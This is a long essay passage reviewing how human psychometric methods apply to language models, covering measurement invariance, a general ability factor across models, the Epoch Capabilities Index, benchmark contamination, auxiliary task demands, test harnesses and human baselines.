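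But the objection doesn't make comparisons of averages any safer. If a questionnaire lacks invariance between two countries, psychologists shouldn't compare the countries' averages on it, and the same goes for people and models. The failures also differ greatly in size. In Peereboom and colleagues' data, people's answers produced a recognisable version of the expected factors, with one extra factor and a few stray items, while the GPT models' answers produced a factor for reverse-scored items. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the correlation between reverse-scored items and the others has the opposite sign in models for all of the Big Five, and differences between human cultures would have to be enormous to match that.

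How much invariance is needed depends on the claim. "This model is more agreeable than the average person" compares averages between models and people, which requires equal loadings and intercepts. No study described here has found them. "This persona is more extraverted than that one" compares two characters played by one model, which requires invariance between personas. The results of Serapio-García and colleagues give some support for this. "Models with high scores on this scale will behave in a certain way" requires scores to correlate with behaviour across models, but doesn't require invariance between models and people. For sexism and racism, that correlation was weak or negative.

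New tests would have to meet the same requirements. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be, or whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, which makes any test hard to calibrate. They also doubt that researchers can assume invariance between different models. Meyer and colleagues propose a simple fix for existing questionnaires, reversing the answer scale for half of the items to separate bias from the trait, but nobody has tried it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* presents a questionnaire designed for language models, but self-reports again diverged from behaviour across 25 models. The problem may lie less in the human origin of the questions than in asking a model to describe itself.

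## Checking whether an intelligence test or exam keeps its meaning

Items on intelligence tests and exams have right answers, so a habit of agreeing doesn't raise the score as it can on a questionnaire. But these scores matter mainly as evidence of broader ability. Completing grids of shapes has little use in itself, and the few hundred questions on a medical exam are useful for estimating how a test-taker would answer thousands of others. How well a score indicates broader ability depends on how abilities correlate in the test-takers. Psychologists have studied these correlations in people for over a century, but in models for only a few years.

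### Why a few items go a long way in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between tests of different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold* and summarise it with a single factor, *g*, for general intelligence, which accounts for 40–50% of the variance in people's scores. This factor depends little on which tests are used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that the *g* from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with the *g* from another, and notes that *g* predicts job performance, education and health.

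The size of the correlation determines how much a score predicts. If a test correlates at *r* with some outcome, the criterion, then the best linear prediction for a person who stands *z* standard deviations above average on the test is

predicted *z* on the criterion = *r* × *z* on the test.

If IQ correlates with an outcome at *r* = 0.5, someone with an IQ of 130 (*z* = 2) is predicted to reach *z* = 1 on that outcome. That is better than about 84% of people, whereas their IQ is higher than about 98%. The prediction is reasonable but uncertain for any one person, because individual outcomes scatter around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.87. Most people with an IQ of 130 fall between *z* = −0.7 and *z* = 2.7.

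To interpret Opus 4.6's score of 130, a researcher needs new estimates of both *z* and *r*, made by comparing models with other models. The correlation could have any value. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* mentions a program from 1964 that could solve parts of intelligence tests. When someone writes a program for one kind of puzzle, its score on that puzzle doesn't help predict how well it will do on anything else.

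Even in people, researchers disagree about what causes *g*. Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, thought it was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that scores correlate because tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. If the mind has many small, independent processes and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests share half of their processes. Their scores then correlate at 0.5, about as strongly as in people, even though no process is general. In other theories, abilities help one another develop. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Predictions about people rely only on the regularity.

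### A general factor across models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. They took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered skills such as school arithmetic, knowledge of academic subjects and choosing a sensible end to a story. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

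These models were from early 2024 or before, but the result has held up. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks.

Taken at face value, these percentages make models more "general" than people. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the largest component accounts for

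[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

of the variance. Five tests with the human average of about 0.475 would give 58%, so the fair comparison for Krakauer's five benchmarks is 58% and not 40–50%.

More of the difference comes from the choice of sample. Among children aged four to eighteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because older children are better at all of them. Models released over several years present the same problem. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When he removed this trend, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. That is still large, but 19 models is a small sample, and he calls his conclusions provisional.

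Model size may matter as well. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. Controlling for the number of parameters in each model lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size, and offers a statistical model that includes size explicitly. This model yields two large factors, which account for 41% and 36% of the variance that the tasks share, whereas a conventional analysis yields one dominant factor, which accounts for 72%.

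In the thesis's own results, however, a version without size gives almost the same split (41% and 37%), provided the scores go through the same logistic transformation. The dominant factor therefore seems to disappear because of the transformation rather than because of size. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, but it also shows that size does not explain everything.

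What remains may still reflect how much effort a company put into each model. A company that spends more on a model tends to give it more and better data and longer post-training, which raise many scores at once. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that companies train them towards well-known benchmarks. Any of these could produce a general factor without a general mechanism, just as Thomson's overlapping processes could in people.

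Krakauer also subtracted the general factor to look for specialised abilities. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that the general factor hides trade-offs, but most of that average is built into the method. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general factor, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero must correlate at −1/4 on average. The positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53) are more interesting, but with 19 models they are only a hint of separate abilities.

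Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of "intelligence" because the models may be showing *achievement*, skill at what they have already learned, rather than a capacity to deal with new problems. Finding *g* in people doesn't settle that question either, but the concern is stronger for models because they have been trained on much of the internet.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

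The prediction claim can survive without an explanation of the general factor. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses the correlations directly in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

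1 / (1 + exp[−*α*(*C* − *D*)]),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A statistical program estimates all three from the published scores. Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's example have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score about 39% on the flatter one and 25% on the steeper one, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

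Epoch AI's scores look like IQs but have no norm group. Epoch fixed the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 150 does not mean "above 99.9% of people". According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do with IQ, so ten points at one place on the scale need not be the same improvement as ten points at another.

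Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates such figures. Someone choosing a model usually compares recent ones, so relying on the published correlation will make them too confident that a model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another. If the recent models' scores on one benchmark vary only half as much as in the whole collection, an ordinary correlation *r* shrinks to 0.5*r*/√(1 − 0.75*r*²), so 0.73 becomes about 0.47.

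Kearns tested prediction more directly, by estimating the models' capabilities from 18 of the 19 tasks and using them to predict scores on the remaining one. Each task was left out in turn. The relationship between capabilities and scores was learned from the lowest 80% of results on that task, then used to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's method and 1.47 with an older method that extracts components from the scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting from parameter count alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56, so scores on some tasks contain information about others that parameter count doesn't.

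Any single number also leaves something out. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can have a low index and still be very capable in its field. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second dimension beyond general capability and names it after Anthropic's Claude models. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative evaluation method, points out that an aggregate score predicts performance in use only if the conditions of use resemble the test, which is a lot to assume for models that people use for so many different tasks.

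### Leaked, faulty and altered items

All these analyses take the benchmark scores as given, but SWE-bench Verified shows how flawed such scores can be. In this benchmark, models try to fix real bugs from software projects, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

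The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so a total can look plausible even when both are present. A model that fixes every bug correctly may still fail many of the 82 problems, while a model that has memorized the published fixes will pass them. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability.

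The obvious remedy for contamination is to use new, unpublished items. Another is to alter a familiar item so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Tomer Ullman did this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), with stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand what other people believe. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so the right answer is that Sam expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 answered such stories correctly. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that Sam would expect chocolate.

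That model is long obsolete. A correct answer from a current one would prove little, because the transparent-bag version has been online since 2023, and altered test items can end up in training data just as the originals can. Kearns cites studies up to 2025 in which paraphrasing a question, or using different names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores considerably.

In a newer example, Haznitrama and colleagues used a program to generate puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test much like Mensa's, but with strings of characters instead of shapes. Each model attempted 200 puzzles twice, once with eight answers to choose from and once without. Without the choices, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 69% to 55.5%, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 60.5%. Groups of nine people averaged about 43% with choices and 44% without.

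With 200 puzzles, a change of six or seven points could be chance, so GPT-5's rise means little. The other two models' scores fell by too much to be chance, but both models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off because it had used up the space for their answers, so the result may not apply to the way people normally use them. Still, a ranking of the three models would put GPT-5 last with answer choices and first without them, even though the abstract rules to work out were the same in both versions. A test-maker who wants to measure reasoning would have to decide which format to use, or average the scores from several.

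### Whether hard items for people are hard for models

Examiners assume that people who can solve hard problems can almost always solve easier ones, so an examiner who sees a candidate solve differential equations doesn't check whether the candidate can add. If this assumption fails for language models, their success on hard questions is weaker evidence of basic skills than a person's would be.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared people's judgments of difficulty with the errors of several families of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Models made more errors on items that people considered hard, but even the largest made errors on easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could trust the answer. Those models are out of date, but the best chatbot in 2026 still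 fell short of a perfect score on the Google DeepMind test of deliberately easy questions.

Haznitrama and colleagues asked whether the same versions of a test are hard for models and people. Their tests include a search for hidden tokens and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without notice. Each test has easier and harder versions, with text or pictures. The median correlation between two people's difficulty orders was 0.79. GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The other eight models had correlations near zero or below, so they did relatively well on some versions where people struggled.

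Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the two best models share some structure with human cognition, but the evidence is weak. Their p-values fit a comparison of only about ten test versions, in which case GPT-5's true correlation could be anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.9. Searching twelve boxes is also harder than searching eight for almost any system, so a model could partly match the human order of difficulty without sharing that structure. The result does show that most of these models, all fairly recent, did not follow the human order even on tests this simple.

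This affects any attempt to put people and models on one scale. Epoch AI's formula gives each test-taker a single capability number, and every slope is positive, so whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that the data contradict this. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles that many models fail, such as those in ARC-AGI, which the next section describes. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored 94.6%.

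The Lab therefore estimated four abilities for each model and for nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. As of late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts. The puzzle estimate is uncertain. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the Lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with such assumptions, four of its ten runs gave a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

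### Profiles of abilities in place of one score

An IQ study of 18 models gives a simpler example of how an average can hide uneven abilities. Petrova (2026) describes the study, by Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The researchers used a set of IQ tests from 1996 with 14 sections. The smallest models had estimated IQs of 89 to 110, and the largest 111 to 131. Although the study came out in 2026, it tested systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, which newer models have long overtaken, so these scores don't reflect current models. The unevenness is more instructive, as the best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on questions in words and about 103 on questions in pictures.

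A gap of 22 points can also occur in people. If two tests correlate at 0.5, the difference between a person's two IQs has a standard deviation of 15 points, and about one person in seven has a gap of 22 or more in either direction. The scores on individual sections were stranger. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger figure, and none exceeded 20% on finding the missing number in a sequence. Nobody would expect those scores from a person who averaged 125. Bing Chat also scored differently in its "creative", "precise" and "balanced" modes, with the creative mode reaching 132. The modes used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions, so the test partly measured the effect of the instructions.

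Two recent frameworks score abilities separately to account for this unevenness. Both are meant to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory places *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of a total "AGI Score".

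GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which is now over a year old, scored 57%. The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning on new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. No exam would reveal that last weakness, but users notice it because the model does not learn from one conversation to the next unless software around it keeps notes.

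Adding up the ability scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with zero for long-term memory and full marks on everything else would score 90%, although a person with that profile would need constant care. If one multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Only 100% has a clear meaning under the definition, and lower totals depend on how one combines the scores.

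*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related criticism. The human theory has independent support, but that evidence doesn't cover the decisions Hendrycks and colleagues made when they adapted the tests to machines, chose the weights and set the pass mark. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system must act on its own or only perform well when prompted.

More fundamentally, the theory's categories describe how people differ. Psychologists separate reading from subject knowledge because some people are better at one and some at the other. Among the models Ilić and Gignac tested, the two merged into a single factor. The Policy Lab's four abilities, which include long computer tasks and a group of older question-answering tests, don't match the human list either. The ten categories can still serve as a checklist of things people can do, but they aren't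 necessarily ten separate abilities in a model, which is again the problem of measurement invariance.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, uses a different list of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues specify what a system has to accomplish but not how. They propose testing each faculty with unpublished, independently checked tasks in varied formats. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell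 and colleagues see large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Percentiles in a real sample are clearly better than percentages of an invented maximum, but they also need careful reading. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But if any two faculties correlate at 0.5 in people and scores follow bell curves, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. A system that achieves this has a broader profile than most people, and one that falls short on a single faculty may be no more uneven than the average human. The same problem affects the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues, who would need to be good at everything at once.

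A profile can also show more than abilities. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) want profiles to include, for instance, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. Two models with the same exam score can differ greatly in both, and the difference may matter more than a few exam points to a doctor or lawyer who relies on them.

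There is little evidence on whether a profile predicts a model's performance better than a single score. Haznitrama and colleagues provide some. Scores on their picture version of the matrix puzzles were almost unrelated to the average of standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. A single general score would have missed that link. But the 0.87 correlation is based on six models, and both tests consist of visual puzzles, so it is weak evidence about performance on real tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is weak at planning to struggle with long projects, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how strongly a weakness in each faculty affects real tasks.

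## Testing people and models under comparable conditions

Any test score depends partly on how the tester ran the test. Two students with the same knowledge of maths can get different marks if only one has a calculator. Comparisons of people and language models contain many such differences, and at least one well-known human advantage disappeared when a researcher removed them.

### Competence and performance

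Millière and Rathkopf define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and *competence* as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to separate speakers' knowledge of grammar from their slips and hesitations. People often use it to argue that language models capture only patterns of usage, but Millière thinks this conclusion may be premature (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

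A student's test score can overstate their competence if they cheat, or understate it if they panic. Researchers who study animals have met both problems. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. They see a machine equivalent in image-recognition networks that match people on ordinary photographs but fail on photographs with alterations people can't see.

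Dogs are the opposite case. In one test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and early studies concluded that they can't keep track of hidden objects. Later research showed that the container distracts them, and other tests suggest that they do keep track. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models' trouble with large sums. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, but a model receives a long number in awkward chunks. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

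The dogs' distraction is an *auxiliary demand*, something the task requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf count a feature of a task as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of that ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give arithmetic as an example. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas putting the sums into a story changes its auxiliary demands.

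A model's defenders can blame almost any failure on some auxiliary demand. This excuse is credible only if the score recovers when a tester removes the demand. Even then, the tester may also have removed part of the problem.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models, the most familiar being *task demands* like those above. They add that a task demand can be trivial for people but serious for a model, so testers can't identify these demands by relying on their own sense of what is easy.

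*Limiting computation at test time* is like asking someone to do long multiplication without pen and paper. A model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces the first token of its answer. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, gives it another round of computation with each new token and a record of what it has worked out so far. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, and a tester can usually limit how many tokens they use. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which raising this limit improved scores on difficult maths and science questions without changing the model's weights.

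Another of their examples involves no writing. The tester can choose how many times Huginn, an experimental model, repeats its internal computation. One item was about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" as the missing word, but after more repetitions it ranked "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher.

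*Interference between mechanisms* occurs when a system has a method that works but another process disrupts it, as when a bilingual child can't name an object in one language because the word from the other comes first. Researchers have seen this in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The networks had already developed a general method, but memorised answers kept disrupting it on new sums until later in training. Interference is the hardest of the three to establish because it can't be identified from wrong answers alone.

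### Nested grammar

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the subject of "holds" is "man" and the subject of "are" is "keys". To get "holds" right, a reader has to connect it to the singular "man", despite the plural nouns "keys" and "cabinets" on either side of "man".

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences. They checked whether each model gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without a phrase like "near the cabinets", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With the phrase, they did worse than chance when the nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in the example. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that these models fall short in recursive processing, the ability to handle a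 structure nested inside another of the same kind.

The human results came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). In its experiment, 61 students in Milan read Italian sentences one word at a time and reported any errors. The experimenters told them what to look for, gave them 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and provided feedback after every answer. GPT-2 got only the beginning of an English sentence. Even with this help, the students were only just better than chance on the inner verb of the long sentences (*p* = 0.028).

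Andrew Lampinen, then at Google DeepMind, helped the models too, by putting two example sentences in the prompt. This was less information than the students had received. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes the experiment, which tested two versions of the model Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences, while the larger one beat them on almost everything. Both improved further with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people.

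Two example sentences seem too few to have taught the models the grammar, and the students had far more opportunity to learn from practice and feedback. But Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt. He used Chinchilla, which is much larger than GPT-2, so his result doesn't show that GPT-2 would have succeeded with examples. Still, going from two examples to eight improved the same models' performance, so context matters by itself. The exchange removes the evidence for a human advantage in this task, but it doesn't settle whether people and models process the sentences in similar ways.

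The models' new advantage calls for the same caution. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that models beat people on most linguistic tasks because models have perfect access to earlier words, whereas people have to remember them. Linguists usually attribute people's failures on deeply nested sentences to limited memory, not ignorance of the grammar. If memory is an auxiliary demand when people fail, a model's success on the same sentences may show better memory rather than better knowledge of grammar.

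Using a reasoning model would make the conditions unequal again, because it could write out which noun belongs to which verb before answering, while the students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't look back. For a fair comparison, people would need the printed sentence, a pencil and no time limit, and they would probably make very few mistakes.

### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

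A linguist who wants to know whether a person finds a sentence grammatical usually asks them. A language model can also be tested by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

Hu and Frank used both methods on 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To ask a model, they showed it both sentences, in both orders, and checked whether it preferred "1" or "2" as the answer. Reading the probabilities generally gave better results. When asked, some models picked the right sentence no more often than chance, although their probabilities distinguished the two sentences well.

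Hu and Frank call the difference between the two methods the *demand gap*, and they predicted that it would be larger for weaker models, just as extra demands trouble younger children more. They measured the gap in log odds, which are ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] for accuracy *a*, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. In raw percentages, the gap would shrink for strong models merely because their scores can't exceed 100%. The gap did shrink as models got larger, though the evidence was weak for grammar (*p* = 0.046) and stronger when the models had to predict the last word of a passage.

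They also compared writing an answer with choosing from a list, and found that the gap on number puzzles was again smaller for larger models. This result is less convincing, because guessing alone could produce it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and, when given two options, guesses on the rest. It will be right a share *k* of the time when it has to write the answer, and *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 when it can choose. For *k* = 0.1 that is 10% against 55%, a gap of 2.4 in log odds. For *k* = 0.8 it is 80% against 90%, a gap of 0.8. With more options the effect is smaller but goes the same way. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, since a guesser gets 50% with either method.

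All 13 models had only been through pretraining, so nobody had trained them to answer questions. Newer results suggest that such training can reverse the ranking of the methods. Lappin reports a 2026 study in which Jang and colleagues compared models with people who rated how natural sentences sound. For single sentences, a raw probability is a poor score, because it falls with every additional word and with every rare one. Researchers therefore correct it, for example with

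score(*S*) = [log *P*(*S*) − log *P*ᵤ(*S*)] / |*S*|,

where *P*(*S*) is the model's probability for the sentence, *P*ᵤ(*S*) is the probability it would have if each word occurred independently at its usual frequency, and |*S*| is its length. Jang and colleagues used a normalised probability too, though not necessarily this one. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.72 for InternVL3-8B and 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers simply asked these models for a rating, the correlations were higher, at 0.88 and 0.84. But llava-1.5, which according to Lappin had no training in following prompts, reached only 0.39 when asked, while its probabilities did about as well as those of the other models.

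A failure to give a correct judgement is weak evidence against a small or untrained model, as Hu and Frank argued. It is better evidence against a current chatbot, because its developers trained it to answer questions. Testers often have to ask for judgements anyway. Hu and Frank, for example, had to leave out commercial models because they couldn't get the probabilities they needed. Measuring the probability a reasoning model gives a sentence also leaves out any working the model would normally do before it answers.

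### Analogies in altered alphabets

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

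Ordinary alphabetical sequences are common in training text, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet. They printed a new order above each puzzle, with two to twenty letters moved, or replaced the letters with a row of symbols. If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, the letter after *l* is *e*, so the right answer is now i j k e. On the simplest puzzles, 263 people recruited online did about as well with unfamiliar alphabets as with the normal one, while the GPT models' scores fell sharply. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. People and models both did poorly on harder puzzles, which combined several changes.

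In response to this kind of test, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new alphabets require counting. In their view, a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and language models count badly. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code to number the letters, it did roughly as well as people.

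Lewis and Mitchell argue that solvers don't need the letters' positions and only have to see which letter comes next in the printed row. They had also checked that the models could do this, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time. They add that code helped less on puzzles that required sorting letters or repairing a sequence. Millière and Rathkopf partly side with Webb and colleagues, arguing that even someone who doesn't number the letters has to keep track of how many steps to take, which is easier for a person who can look back at the row.

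Trouble with counting could plausibly explain errors on puzzles that skip several letters, but it is a weak explanation for errors on those that move a single step. It also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used number grids with one empty cell, which Webb and colleagues had always put at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the empty cell's location in all nine positions of a test grid. Perhaps a system that continues text handles a gap at the end better than one in the middle. That would also be an auxiliary demand, but nobody has tested this explanation by removing the demand.

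Another difference, which neither side emphasized, was the opportunity to work through the puzzles. People had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 letter puzzles, or about two minutes each, while the GPT models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Lewis and Mitchell chose this condition because the original claim was about solving new problems without help or training, and they left reasoning models for later work. Their results show that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could not reliably solve the altered puzzles when they had to answer immediately. It is still unclear whether the models lacked the ability or the computation.

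A reasoning model can number the letters in its chain of thought, so difficulty with counting is a much weaker excuse for its failures. If it still fails on the altered alphabets, that is stronger evidence of a missing ability than GPT-4's failure was. If it succeeds by numbering letters, Lewis and Mitchell can still object to the method, arguing that arithmetic is against the spirit of these puzzles.

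### The harness as part of the result

In a test that takes many steps, the harness presents items and records answers. According to van Duijn and colleagues, it also writes the prompts, calls other programs and keeps track of what has happened so far.

In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI tests, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces these puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Suppose a tester runs one model on these games with two harnesses. The first is the same for all companies' models. The second uses features that the model's developer designed for managing its context, and the model scores much higher with it.

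A long game produces a long record, and the harness selects which parts of it the model will process on the next move. If it drops the move on which the model learned what a button does, the model has to learn this again, whereas a person can rely on memory. One can therefore see the better harness as removing an auxiliary demand, much as a notepad does. But the games test whether a player can learn from experience, and retaining what one has learned is arguably part of that. On this view, the harness supplies part of the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

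The score with the common harness is the safer choice for ranking models, although the same software can suit some models better than others. The higher score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model can do in practice, provided that customers get the same features. If engineers had tuned the harness to these particular games, they would deserve part of the credit for the score. Both scores measure the model and the harness together, so a headline that gives only one of them is incomplete unless it names the harness.

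### Choosing the human baseline

Human scores can be just as ambiguous. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reports that people averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but that at least two people solved each task. "Human level" could therefore mean 60% or 100%, and a model that scores 80% could be described as above or below it.

The higher figure depends on how many people try each task. If each person solves a task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two out of *n* people solve it is

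1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With *p* = 0.6, the chance that at least two people solve a task is 36% in a group of two, 91% in a group of five and 99.8% in a group of ten. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the figures for five and ten people too high, but a large enough group will still solve nearly everything that is solvable. The 100% figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't describe any one person, and a group could only submit that many correct answers if someone could tell which members were right. By the same arithmetic, ten independent runs of a model that is right 60% of the time would solve almost every task at least twice. A single run should therefore be compared with a single person, and a group of runs with a group of people.

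In *Response*, an early reply to the GPT-3 study, Hodel and West (2023) gave their altered puzzles to people only to confirm that the puzzles were sound, not to set a score for GPT-3 to reach. This use of a human baseline is modest but valuable. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people also did badly on the harder puzzles with symbols, so a model's failure on those is weak evidence of how it compares with people.

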